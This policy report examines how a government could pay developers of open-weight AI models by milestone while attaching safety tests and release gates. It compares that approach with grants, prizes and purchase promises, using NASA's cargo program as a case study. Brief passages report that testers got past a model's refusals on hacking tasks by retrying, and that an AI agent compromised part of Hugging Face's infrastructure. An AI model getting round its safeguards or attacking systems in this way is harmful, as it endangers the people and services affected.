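# Paying for Open AI Models by Milestone, with Safety Conditions

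## Milestone funding, open models and the reason to combine them

A milestone payment is a fixed sum that a funder pays only after checking that a developer has reached an agreed result. Governments have used such payments to develop new technology, most famously in NASA's cargo program, which paid private companies to develop spacecraft that could supply the International Space Station. Some Americans now want their government to help pay for AI models that anyone may download, and milestone payments are one way to do it. In such a program, the funder is a public body, the developer builds the model, and the evaluator tests it.

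### Four ways to pay for the same work

Suppose an agency has $10 million and wants a small language model that can answer farmers' questions about crop disease. It could give a university a grant to carry out a research plan, usually paid in instalments. The university must do the work honestly and report regularly, but it does not have to deliver a working model. If the model turns out to be useless, the agency has spent its money and the university has still kept to the agreement. If the work needs another $3 million, the university must find it elsewhere or do less.

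Under a cost-plus contract the agency repays the developer's costs and adds a fee. Say the two sides expect costs of $9.2 million and settle on a fee of $0.8 million. If the costs come in $3 million higher, the agency pays $13 million. This suits work that nobody can price in advance, since few companies would otherwise take it on, but it gives the developer little reason to be thrifty. (A fixed-price contract does the opposite: the company bears any overrun.)

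With a prize, the agency offers the $10 million to the first team whose model passes a published test, and pays nothing until then. If four teams spend $4 million each and one wins, the other three lose their money. The agency risks very little, but only teams that can finance the whole attempt will enter, and the agency has hardly any say in how they do the work.

Suppose the agency now chooses one developer and splits the $10 million into four milestone payments: $1 million for a design and proof that the developer has raised its own money, $2 million for a prototype, $3 million for passing independent tests and $4 million for delivery. The developer expects to spend $14 million. It accepts the $4 million difference, its cost share, because it hopes to earn that back from other customers. If the project runs $3 million over budget, the cost share rises to $7 million and the agency pays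 no more. If the developer gives up after the prototype, the agency has spent $3 million and still has $7 million to offer someone else.

This arrangement depends on the other customers. A company with nothing to sell afterwards has no commercial reason to pay a share of the costs, which is a problem when it must give the product away.

### What publishing the weights means

A language model's core is a list of billions of numbers, called weights. Training is expensive and adjusts these numbers until the model responds to text with useful text. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, while developers of open-weight models put them online for anyone to download, run and modify. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* points out that the training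 code and data for open-weight models usually stay private.

A fully open model comes with its training data, code and records as well as its weights. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) counts Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi among the open-weight families, and OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, among those whose data and code are also public. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between because NVIDIA releases much, but not all, of their training data. People in the industry often call any of these models "open source". Anyone can test an open-weight model, but to find out why it behaves as it does, a researcher may well need to know what its developer trained it on.

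The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair faulty safeguards or withdraw the model, because it controls access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, because copies can pass to private machines that nobody monitors. The developer can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and this safeguard stays in the weights after release. But people who hold the weights can often train the refusals out, and sometimes they don't need to. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by trying the same tasks a few more times. The developer can release a corrected version, but nobody is obliged to replace the old one.

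### Open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models trailed closed ones as of 3 December 2026. Raschka took each open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score among open models, 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

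A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag also leaves out models that the closed labs have built but not released, as Raschka notes, so the true gap may be greater.

Other measurements give roughly similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. On hacking tasks, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models were roughly four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. This difference matters for any plan to pay by test score, because one likely reason for it is that developers tune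 their models to tests they can see, though the two groups of tests may also measure different things.

The gap also varies widely by task. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo solved 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a programming test, slightly more than the closed models Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On a test of scientific computing, Ergo scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9%.

China's lead in open models is larger in use than in quality. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. China had passed the United States in the summer of 2025. Downloads are a crude measure of use because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same small models. About three quarters of the downloads they tracked went to models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which are tiny by current standards.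 A government that paid for one very large American model might therefore close the gap in quality but barely narrow the gap in use.

### The case for public money, and the case against

One reason for a government to care about open models is that American companies depend on models whose makers answer to Beijing. According to the Hudson Institute, Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones. Closed American models are not always an adequate substitute. American Action Forum describes how an AI agent running on OpenAI's models compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, but the material triggered the model's safeguards, which blocked the work. It then completed the analysis with an open-weight model from the Chinese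 company Z.ai.

The market may also fail to supply American open models that are strong enough. A company that gives away its weights lets every rival host sell access to them. This is the familiar argument for public funding of anything whose benefits its maker cannot collect. Arcee, a Silicon Valley start-up, spent most of its remaining cash training an open-weight model, and its chief executive said that almost every leading venture capital firm had turned it down, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

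The best-known American call for action of this kind is The ATOM Project, an essay and petition published in August 2025 (the name stands for American Truly Open Models). Its central recommendation is that the United States maintain several laboratories devoted to open models, each with more than 10,000 leading-edge chips, the estimated number a laboratory needs to try out ideas quickly during a large training run. The argument for concentrating the chips is that spreading them over many universities would produce no leading model. Several laboratories are recommended because one may fail and because they can learn from each other. The ATOM Project calls for companies, philanthropies and government agencies to fund the work together, with a directive to release the models openly. Lambert, who made the case for the project, compiled the download figures above with one other person, and both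 say they want the figures to inspire investment.

Industry joined in the following summer with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. It first had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA, and a later version has more than 250, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI but not Anthropic. The signatories want policymakers to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They do not propose any test that a model should pass before release. Many of them sell chips, hosting or software that open models make more valuable.

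In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the US needed more open models, as Revell reported in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026). The same day, the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supported a similar appeal from a university-led group.

The proposal closest to a milestone program came later that month. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a future product, or top up its price, if it meets a stated standard. The government would publish criteria for performance and safety, pay a set sum to American laboratories whose open-weight models met them, and take no shares in return. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. Because the government would pay only on delivery,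 a company in Arcee's position would still have to persuade investors to fund it until then. Hedlin expects the promise to persuade them, whereas a milestone program would pay some of the money during development.

There are serious objections to spending any money. Amazon released Ergo without such a program, and a subsidy that pays companies for what they would have done anyway achieves nothing. There may also be cheaper inducements. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes offering laboratories protection from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate on security, if they release open-weight models on a regular schedule after independent risk evaluations.

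The safety objection is more serious. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed systems to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. If public funding shortens the lag, defenders have less time to prepare. How much this matters depends on which open models are already available. A funded model that is weaker than the latest Kimi in every dangerous respect adds little to what attackers can download today, but a stronger one permanently gives them new abilities.

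### Conditions in return for payment

Public money would, however, give the government a say that it now largely lacks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, favours open models but calls the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer", and the federal framework for testing models before release is officially voluntary. A funder can make payment depend on a safety evaluation, which tests whether the model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. It can also insist on a release gate, which is a decision somebody must make, based on stated evidence, before the developer publishes the weights. And it can require the developer to disclose how it trained the model. Without new legislation, an agency would struggle to impose any of these conditions on an unwilling company that funds its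 own work.

Milestone payments suit open models because they let the funder enforce safety conditions before release. Once the weights are public, the funder can refuse the last payment but cannot get the weights back. Under a grant, most of the money may have been paid by then. The sponsor of a prize may not see the model until it is finished, or even released. A milestone agreement can require an evaluation before publication and let the funder hold back enough money to make the developer wait for it.

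The conditions bind only developers who accept the money. They do not apply to Moonshot, and Amazon can afford to decline. A start-up that investors have refused will accept many conditions, while a rich company will weigh the payment against the delay and disclosure required and may decline. So the program has most influence over developers who could not have built the model without it. This is somewhat reassuring, because the funder also bears most responsibility for the existence of those models.

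The scheme raises two doubts. The first is capture, in which a program's decisions serve the parties it pays or answers to instead of its stated purpose. Few developers can train a leading model, so the funder will soon depend on two or three of them, and they will know far more about the models than its own staff do. The officials who chose a developer will be reluctant to announce that its model is too dangerous to publish, especially if their superiors have promised the public an answer to China. An evaluator who hopes for the next contract also has a reason to please whoever awards it. Even without corruption, these pressures could erode the safety conditions through a series of waivers that each seem reasonable when granted.

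The other doubt is that the program will stagnate, with its targets, tests or suppliers falling behind the technology. Kimi's weights and the closed model it matched were released about two months apart, and negotiating a public contract can easily take longer than that. By the time a developer meets a target that looked ambitious at signing, equally capable models may be free to download, and the government will still owe the full price. Outdated safety tests are worse than outdated targets, because a model can pass the tests while having dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test for when the parties signed. Letting officials update the terms during the contract would also let them weaken the safety tests, and the developer may press them to do so.

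## How NASA's cargo program paid for results

In 2005 NASA expected to retire its space shuttles within five years and needed another way to supply the International Space Station. Michael Griffin, the agency's new head, set aside $500 million to find out whether private companies could make the deliveries. The program he started, Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), ran from 2006 to 2013 and produced two new rockets and two new cargo spacecraft. NASA published the standard account, Hackler's *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (2014), with a preface by the program's manager, so it judges the program favorably. A less favorable account is Chaplain's *Commercial Launch Vehicles* (2011), testimony to Congress by an official of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending.

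The $500 million was far too little to develop even one such system in NASA's usual way. NASA was also building its own rocket and capsule, and at first it did not rely much on COTS, which some of its engineers saw as a side bet. Under the plan, companies would first develop and demonstrate their spacecraft with NASA's help, and NASA would then buy regular deliveries under ordinary contracts. For the development step, NASA used an "other transaction", a US agreement that is neither a standard procurement contract nor a grant and is exempt from many of the rules for both.

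### Asking for deliveries instead of designs

NASA published its call for proposals in January 2006. Companies could offer any combination of four capabilities: carrying equipment that works in open space, carrying cargo that needs a pressurised hold, bringing such cargo back to Earth, and carrying crew. A company that offered a pressurised hold had to show that it could deliver 8,400 kilograms a year. Each company chose the size of its spacecraft, the number of flights and the launch site. NASA encouraged designs that would also suit other customers.

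The station was harder to fit into this scheme because a visiting spacecraft can collide with it or damage its solar panels with exhaust. NASA had thousands of requirements for anything that came near, and imposing them on every bidder would have meant dictating designs again. NASA therefore let companies demonstrate their spacecraft elsewhere in orbit, but any company that chose the station had to accept its rules. Most chose it because they hoped to win the delivery contract later. A small NASA team condensed the rules into about 130 pages, and the companies could challenge each rule. By 2010 the two sides had made more than 70 changes to the document without changing the payments.

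Twenty companies sent in 21 proposals. To help judge them, NASA hired a venture capitalist, Alan Marty, who told the agency's engineers that a company's ability to raise money mattered even more than its technical ability. After visiting six finalists, NASA clearly favoured SpaceX, a four-year-old company with fewer than 100 employees that had not yet reached orbit. For the other place, NASA had to choose between Rocketplane Kistler, which had a good design but shaky finances, and SpaceDev, which had sounder finances but a weaker design. The official in charge of the selection found his advisers evenly split, and he chose the better design despite Marty's advice. In August 2006 NASA signed agreements worth $278 million with SpaceX and $207 million with Rocketplane Kistler.

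### Milestones, checks and payments

Each company proposed its own milestones and a payment for each, then negotiated both with NASA. The milestones came roughly once a quarter, and each had a description, success criteria and a planned date. NASA could end an agreement if the company failed to perform, but it gave up its usual right to cancel for its own convenience, because investors dislike projects that a government can drop at will.

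The program office never had more than 14 civil servants, so it borrowed engineers from other parts of NASA to judge designs, more than 100 of them over the years. After the company handed over its documents, the reviewers had two or three weeks to write down their objections, of which there could be as many as 600. NASA removed the duplicates and irrelevant ones, and the company answered the rest. The company then presented the outcome to a review board that it chaired itself, and it could reject the engineers' advice on anything except safety. NASA paid for a demonstration flight only after its experts had gone through the flight data. Once NASA had approved a milestone, the company received the money within three days, whereas an ordinary contractor might wait 30.

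Even a simple-looking milestone could need interpretation. Orbital Sciences, an established maker of small rockets and satellites that joined the program in 2008, was to be paid for completing the first stage of its rocket. Its engineers found it more practical to attach parts of the second stage before the first was finished. Read literally, the milestone required them to take the rocket apart. NASA's project executive questioned whether that made sense, and NASA instead inspected the half-built stages and checked the paperwork for the missing parts.

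The table below gives some of Orbital's milestones. The flight dates come from Hackler. The payments and other dates come from Chaplain and from *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned*, a set of slides by the program's managers (Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues, 2013). Some planned dates are ones that NASA and Orbital had already revised.

| Milestone | Payment | Planned | Completed |
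|---|---|---|---|
| Program plan review | $10 million | March 2008 | On time |
| Requirements review for the demonstration | $20 million | June 2008 | On time |
| Preliminary design review of the whole system | $20 million | April 2009 | May 2009 |
| Test of the spacecraft's electronics | $10 million | August 2009 | On time |
| Second safety review for the station | $10 million | August 2009 | November 2009 |
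| Final design review of the whole system | $10 million | September 2009 | March 2010 |
| Core of the spacecraft's service module assembled | $7.5 million | December 2009 | August 2010 |
| Test flight of the rocket (added later) | $4 million | October 2011 | April 2013 |
| Demonstration flight to the station | $2.5 million | December 2010, then March 2011 | September–October 2013 |

The agreement's purpose was a flight to the station, but that flight earned Orbital only $2.5 million. By May 2011 the company had received $157.5 million of its original $170 million, and neither its rocket nor its spacecraft had flown. SpaceX's payment schedule was similar. By Chaplain's figures, it had collected $253 million of its original $278 million before its Dragon spacecraft first flew in December 2010, and each of its three planned demonstration flights was worth $5 million. COTS is known for paying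 for results, and most of those results were design reviews, ground tests and proof that the company had raised money.

NASA paid most of the money early because companies need cash while they are building. But the last payments were so small that they can hardly have been what made the companies finish. Each company also had a delivery contract worth more than a billion dollars waiting for it. A funder that copied the COTS schedule for an open AI model would have paid almost everything before deciding whether the developer could publish the weights, so it would need some other way to make the developer wait for that decision.

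### How Rocketplane Kistler dropped out

Engineers had been working on Rocketplane Kistler's reusable rocket, the K-1, since the 1990s, but the company still needed several hundred million dollars to finish it. NASA knew funding was the weak point, so it put financial milestones early in the agreement. The company had to raise $40 million by the end of September 2006, another $120 million by February 2007 and $256 million a year after that.

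Rocketplane Kistler raised the $40 million a month late. Its bankers then advised it to raise the rest in one large sum, and NASA agreed to replace the two remaining financial milestones with one of $500 million, due in May 2007. A Canadian pension fund offered more than $200 million, which brought the total to about $300 million. NASA extended the deadline to July, but the rest of the money did not come. In September NASA gave 30 days' notice, and on 18 October 2007 it ended the agreement. It had paid the company $32.1 million for three milestones.

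NASA opened a new competition four days later and gave the remaining $170 million to Orbital in February 2008. This worked very well as a way to stop a failing project, because the government lost only a modest sum and a few months. The failed company's investors did worse, and its assets sold for $25,000 at an auction in 2011.

Randolph Brinkley, the company's president, blamed NASA for not promising to buy deliveries. In the spring of 2007, while he was looking for investors, NASA extended its contract for Russian transport by $719 million. That summer the station's managers indicated that they would commit to only three commercial flights. The mortgage crisis then frightened investors, and limits on foreign ownership restricted the role of the Canadian fund. Brinkley had an obvious interest in this explanation, but Alan Lindenmoyer, who ran COTS, came to much the same view. In a 2010 paper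 that Hackler reprints, he advised NASA not to expect companies to raise money from financial markets unless it would commit to buying their services.

The other companies' histories fit this. Orbital had enough money of its own and did not need financial milestones. SpaceX could draw on the wealth of its founder, Elon Musk, and his friends in Silicon Valley. NASA also gave five losing bidders access to its experts but no money, and three of them withdrew in 2008. One of the three, SpaceHab, said it could not keep meeting its milestones with only its own funds.

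### What the program cost

SpaceX completed its last demonstration in May 2012 and Orbital in the autumn of 2013. NASA had paid SpaceX $396 million, and the company had spent about $454 million of its own. Orbital received $288 million from COTS and spent about $590 million of its own. Other public money, mainly for its launch site in Virginia, brought the government's contribution to Orbital's system to $425 million. Even with that money included, each company paid more than half of the total for its system.

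SpaceX and Orbital both finished nearly three years late. SpaceX had planned to finish in September 2009 and Orbital in December 2010. NASA had expected delays, since new rockets usually have them, and the agreements allowed it to continue as long as a company was making reasonable progress. Because the payments were fixed, the companies should have borne the cost of the delays.

By then, however, NASA had come to depend on COTS. Its own replacement for the shuttle had fallen so far behind that President Obama cancelled it in 2010, and the shuttle was due to stop flying in 2011. In Hackler's words, the cargo companies had become "too important to fail". Congress approved another $300 million, and NASA used most of it to add $118 million in new milestones to each company's agreement. According to Chaplain, the companies had not asked for the money and accepted that overruns were their responsibility.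 NASA was buying extra tests because it was less willing than before to risk failure.

Some of these were tests that NASA would normally require, such as running the spacecraft in a vacuum at extreme temperatures. SpaceX had proposed several of them at the start, but the negotiators dropped them because money was short. Orbital had also wanted a separate test flight of its rocket from the beginning. Lindenmoyer and colleagues credit the added tests with helping Dragon reach the station on its first attempt. The original fixed price was so low partly because it left out important tests. The designers of an AI program with a tight budget could easily leave out safety evaluations to save money in the same way.

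NASA awarded the delivery contracts early for the same reason. It had meant to wait until the companies had demonstrated their spacecraft, but waiting would have left a gap of more than two years in supplies. In December 2008 it promised SpaceX $1.6 billion for 12 flights and Orbital $1.9 billion for eight. SpaceX had reached orbit once, three months earlier, with a smaller rocket. The prices were considerably higher than the companies had projected in their COTS proposals. NASA also paid ahead of results under the new contracts. According to Seradata's *NASA under fire for advancing Orbital Sciences commercial cargo cash* (2013), NASA's inspector general found that Orbital had received up to 70% of the money for six of its eight deliveries before its demonstration flight. A House Science Committee hearing briefing (2011) put NASA's total spending on commercial cargo at more than $1.25 billion,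 without any demonstration at the station.

It is hard to tell how much money this approach saved, because nobody built the same rocket in the traditional way and estimates of what that would have cost depend on the analysts' assumptions. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) used a cost model to estimate that SpaceX's rocket would have cost $3.977 billion in NASA's traditional culture and $1.695 billion in a more commercial one, as Cowing reported in *NASA Study* (2011). Hackler puts the actual cost at about $400 million, a tenth of the higher estimate. But NASA staff visited SpaceX after the initial estimates, according to Scientific American's *NASA Figures Show That Commercial Rocket Costs Less Than Half as Much*, and Hackler gives the range of estimates for a traditional program as $443 million to about $4 billion. The low end of that range is barely above the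 actual cost. It is safer to say that SpaceX built a rocket for a modest sum and that NASA paid less than half of the combined bill for the rocket and the spacecraft.

### Which conditions an open model shares

Lindenmoyer and colleagues attribute the program's success to fixed milestone payments, few firm requirements, several competing companies, generous terms on intellectual property and NASA's commitment to buy. These are all plausible causes, but with only three funded companies it is hard to tell which mattered most. Chaplain points out that ordinary contracts can also include cost sharing and be ended by the government, and that neither kind of agreement guarantees a good outcome. The program's circumstances may therefore explain its success as much as the type of agreement does, and an AI program would need similar circumstances or substitutes for them.

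COTS had a customer in NASA, which needed tens of tonnes of supplies delivered to the space station, and only SpaceX could sell flights on Dragon. As late as 2014 NASA was the only customer for deliveries to orbit, although both companies had sold rocket launches to others. A good open model would have far more users than Dragon, but neither they nor the agency would have to pay its developer. The agency could promise to buy hosting or technical support, but rivals could sell those too. The lack of a customer who must pay the developer is the most serious difference between the two cases, because Rocketplane Kistler failed for lack of one. Hedlin's proposal for an advance market commitment is one attempt to create such a customer.

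Investors have plenty of money for AI, but they are reluctant to fund companies that give their product away. Arcee, a start-up that most venture capital firms refused, is in roughly the same position as Rocketplane Kistler. Amazon is in a position like Orbital's, because it can pay for a model itself and hope to profit elsewhere. A funder that requires companies to pay a large share of the cost will therefore tend to attract companies like Amazon, which are likely to finish the work but are also best placed to resist strict conditions.

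The third condition was a result that anyone could see. On 25 May 2012 an astronaut caught Dragon with the station's robotic arm. A language model's benchmark score is less conclusive, since developers can tune their models to the test. Safety is even harder to prove, because an evaluator can show that a model helps with an attack, but failing to get that help proves little about what other people could get it to do after modifying the weights. COTS had a milder form of this problem. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, recalled years of discussion about how to prove that Dragon met the station's hundreds of requirements.

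A successful demonstration is also only limited evidence of later performance. SpaceX's seventh delivery mission failed about two minutes after liftoff in June 2015, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Response to SpaceX’s June 2015 Launch Failure* (2016). A rocket company can correct the fault in its next rocket, but copies of a faulty open model stay in circulation.

A funder could copy NASA's rule of setting firm requirements only for safety, leaving a model's size, architecture and training methods to the developer and insisting only on safety evaluations. In COTS, though, the rule worked because NASA controlled the station. No spacecraft could make its final approach without permission from mission control, whatever its maker had earned in milestone payments. On Dragon's first visit, a reflection from the station interfered with its sensors. SpaceX ordered it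 to back away, changed the software and tried again, and NASA then approved the capture. Orbital's first spacecraft waited a week in orbit while engineers fixed a mismatch in its navigation software. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates commercial launches, also had to license each launch to protect people on the ground.

Safety in COTS therefore did not depend on the threat of withholding a payment. NASA wanted still more control over flights carrying astronauts, so it added ordinary procurement contracts to its milestone agreements. An open model has no equivalent of the station's safety rules or of a mission control that can stop it, and most of the people it might harm are not parties to the agreement. Because federal testing is voluntary, a milestone agreement would have to provide much of the protection that NASA got from the station's rules and the launch licences.

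NASA had two further advantages. It had been flying spacecraft for half a century, so it could find people who knew what a cracked engine part meant and when a company's explanation was poor. Most of the people who have trained leading AI models work for the companies that an agency would be paying. NASA also still needed cargo taken to the space station when Dragon arrived 32 months late, so the spacecraft was as useful as ever, perhaps more so because the shuttle had retired. An open model that arrived 32 months late would have to compete with free models several generations newer.

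## Choosing between grants, partnerships, prizes, purchase promises and milestone agreements

An agency without NASA's advantages may do better with another form of payment. The American government already supports open models through a grant and through partnerships in which it gives data or computing power instead of money. Other proposals include prizes, purchase promises and payment by use. These arrangements differ in who bears the loss if the model fails and in when the funder pays. For safety, the most important difference is what the developer still owes the funder when the model is finished but not yet public.

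### The grant to the Allen Institute

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $75 million to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit behind OLMo, to build fully open models for scientists. Nvidia is contributing another $77 million, according to NSF. *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*, a notice from the research network CPS-VO, describes Nvidia's contribution as technology, resources and expertise, so the cash probably comes to much less than the advertised $152 million.

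The award is legally a cooperative agreement, which is similar to a grant except that the agency stays involved in the work. As with a grant, the funder bears most of the risk, but NSF does not provide all the money at once. The award runs until July 2030, and by November 2025 NSF had committed $18.1 million of its $75 million, according to NSF's *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science* and HigherGov's *Open multimodal AI infrastructure to accelerate science*.

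Ai2 applied under NSF's *Mid-scale Research Infrastructure-2 (Mid-scale RI-2)* (2023), a call for proposals to build research equipment costing between $20 million and $100 million. Only universities and nonprofits could apply, although companies could be subcontractors. NSF forbade applicants to offer to cover part of the cost themselves, whereas NASA chose its companies partly for their ability to raise money. A grant can therefore fund developers that a milestone program would exclude because they have no investors and nothing to sell.

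It can also be slow. Letters of intent were due in May 2023, and Ai2's award began 27 months later. NSF wanted projects that were ready to build, which is reasonable for a telescope, but nobody in 2023 could have specified the language model scientists would need in 2026. The award avoids this problem by paying for a series of models that Ai2 keeps up to date. By March 2026, Ai2's *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science* listed releases including a new family of language models, a model that analyses video and a set of programming agents. If NSF had promised in 2023 to pay for a particular benchmark score, it might now be paying for something obsolete.

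The program's published conditions cover American-made iron and steel, COVID-19 precautions and the wording researchers must use to thank NSF in interviews. They do not require anyone to test whether a model is dangerous or to decide whether Ai2 should publish it. The award's public description promises "open and evolving evaluations" but does not mention dangerous abilities. NSF officials set additional terms for each award, so the signed agreement may contain more. This freedom also suggests that NSF could have required a test and a decision before release if it had wanted to.

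The lack of a safety gate has probably mattered little so far. Olmo Hybrid, one of the models released under the award, has only 7 billion weights, and far more capable models are already free to download. If Ai2 comes close to the leading models before 2030, NSF will have a better reason to ask for a safety evaluation, and it may not yet have paid out so much of the award that it can't insist on one.

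### Genesis-Science-1, a partnership without a payment

In July 2026 the Department of Energy and Arcee, the start-up that most venture capital firms had refused to fund, announced an open-weight model for scientific computing. It is meant for tasks such as modernising old code or recovering a simulation that stopped halfway. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a model with roughly a trillion weights, to be released "later this year".

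*Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (Arcee AI, 2026) describes a partnership in which Arcee secures the computing power and trains, evaluates and releases the model. The national laboratories supply data, define research tasks, design evaluations and check the results. Neither partner has announced a federal payment, so Arcee carries nearly all the financial risk, while the department risks its scientists' time and some of its reputation. In return, Arcee gets material its competitors lack and a prestigious partner to show investors.

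This kind of arrangement can start quickly because there is little money to negotiate over. The department asked for the first data by 28 August, five weeks after the announcement. The arrangement suits a company that can finance its own training but needs data, expert testers or a first user, and is less useful to one that is short of cash.

On its website for contributors, the Department of Energy (2026) lists five "gates" for screening people who offer data, tests or other material. Reviewers consider whether the material suits the scientific aims, who holds the rights to it and how the program must handle it, whether experts and tests are ready to support it, and whether it will work with the rest of the system. The fifth gate is the final choice of contributors. None of the gates concerns the release of the finished model. Arcee mentions a "release-review process", but the department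 uses this to decide which of its own materials may enter the program. The partners also promise that humans will approve decisions about safety and publication, but that passage is about how researchers will operate the system, not whether Arcee should publish the weights.

So under the published plan, the developer both evaluates and releases the model. The laboratories' scientists will judge whether the model does sound research, but being excellent at chemistry can itself make a model dangerous. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* leaves permissions, evaluations and other controls to the institution that uses the model. This makes sense for a laboratory but does not protect against someone who downloads the weights to misuse them. The omission is strange for a department whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, since few organisations know more about dangerous science.

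There may still be time to correct it, as neither partner appears to have announced a release by early December 2026. But the department has no payment to withhold, and it cannot take back data that Arcee has already used in training. It could refuse to put its name on the release or to share more data, which might well persuade Arcee, depending on how much Arcee values the relationship.

Computing power would give the department more leverage. Under another partnership, described in Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*, the start-up Reflection AI will use the department's computers and supply models that the laboratories can adapt. An agency can cut off computing time halfway through a training run, so it could allocate that time in stages, each after a verified result. This would have much of the effect of milestone payments without the agency paying any money. The department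 has not announced such a schedule. In August the Department of Energy (2026) also invited other organisations to contribute open-weight models, and asked that these have "transparent provenance". That would help an evaluator find out what went into a model, but asking for disclosure does not test whether the model is safe.

### Prizes for safe open models

In March 2025 the Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the White House to offer prizes for American open models. Federal agencies have had general authority to run prize competitions since 2010. The institute suggested some prizes for scientific models, such as those used in drug discovery, and others for general-purpose models that are reliable, are provably free of back doors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and have "demonstrably low misuse potential" even after release. One of its examples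 was the Vesuvius Challenge, a competition that produced an open model for reading carbonised Roman scrolls from X-ray scans.

With a prize, the entrants bear the risk of failure, and the sponsor pays after the judging. Fist (2025) told Congress that the sponsor can also make payment conditional on publishing the model. Prizes attract people an agency would never have thought to approach, but entrants must be able to fund their own attempt, which limits what prizes can achieve. The federal research agencies overseen by the panel Fist addressed offered a little over $60 million in prizes in 2024, less in total than NSF is giving Ai2. Sums like that suit a narrow problem with a clear test better than a general-purpose model that competes with Kimi.

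Unlike the NSF award and Genesis-Science-1, the institute's proposal makes safety part of the result that the government pays for. But safety would be hard to judge. The institute notes that there is no reliable way to detect back doors, so it is unclear how an entrant could prove that a model has none. Low misuse potential is easier to test for, but a model that is bad at everything would pass, so the judges would also have to set a minimum level of ability. They would then have to try to make each model dangerous by retraining it, as an attacker would.

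An even bigger difficulty is that an entrant whose model fails the misuse test loses the prize but still has the model, and ordinary prize rules don't stop the entrant from publishing it. For a start-up that needs attention from investors, publication may be worth more than the prize. A competition could therefore encourage five teams to build powerful models, reward the one whose model is safe and leave the other four free to release theirs. The sponsor could require all entrants to wait for the judges' decision and abide by it, but the strongest teams might then decide not to enter.

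Fist is sceptical about release tests in general. He argues that dangerous abilities will spread even if one developer holds a model back, because others will soon publish something similar. He would prefer American companies to warn the government early about new abilities, so that defenders can repair weak software first. This is a good argument for preparing defences whatever the funder does, but a weaker one against testing a model that public money has made better than every other open model, because holding that model back could delay the spread of dangerous abilities.

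### Promises to buy

An advance market commitment best suits products sold in units. For example, poor countries might be able to pay $2 a dose for a vaccine that a manufacturer would make for $5. A sponsor could promise to add $3 a dose for the first 100 million doses if the vaccine meets a stated standard. The manufacturer could then expect $500 million in sales if the vaccine is good, and the sponsor would pay at most $300 million. The sponsor would pay nothing if the vaccine passed the test but nobody bought it, so buyers provide a second check on quality.

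An open-weight model has no sales for the sponsor to top up, because anyone can copy it for free. Hedlin's proposal therefore relies on set payments, which make the commitment much more like a prize with several winners. The government can't use buyers' decisions to judge the model, so it has to rely on its own tests of performance and safety.

The developer's investors bear the risk until delivery, and they charge for it. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, the developer has a 50% chance of meeting the standard, and payment would come two years after the investors put in their money. To earn an average return of 20% a year, they need an expected payment of $144 million. Because they have only a 50% chance of being paid, the government must promise $288 million. Its expected cost is half of that, $144 million.

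Now suppose that the government covers $50 million of the cost through early milestone payments. The investors put in only $50 million and need to expect $72 million back, so a final payment of $144 million is enough. The government's expected cost falls to $122 million, which is the $50 million it pays early plus half of the final payment. It saves $22 million because it has replaced investors who wanted 20% a year. But if the project fails, the government has lost $50 million, whereas under the purchase promise it would have lost nothing. (The calculation ignores the government's own cost of borrowing, the time between the early payments and any income the developer might earn from the model.)

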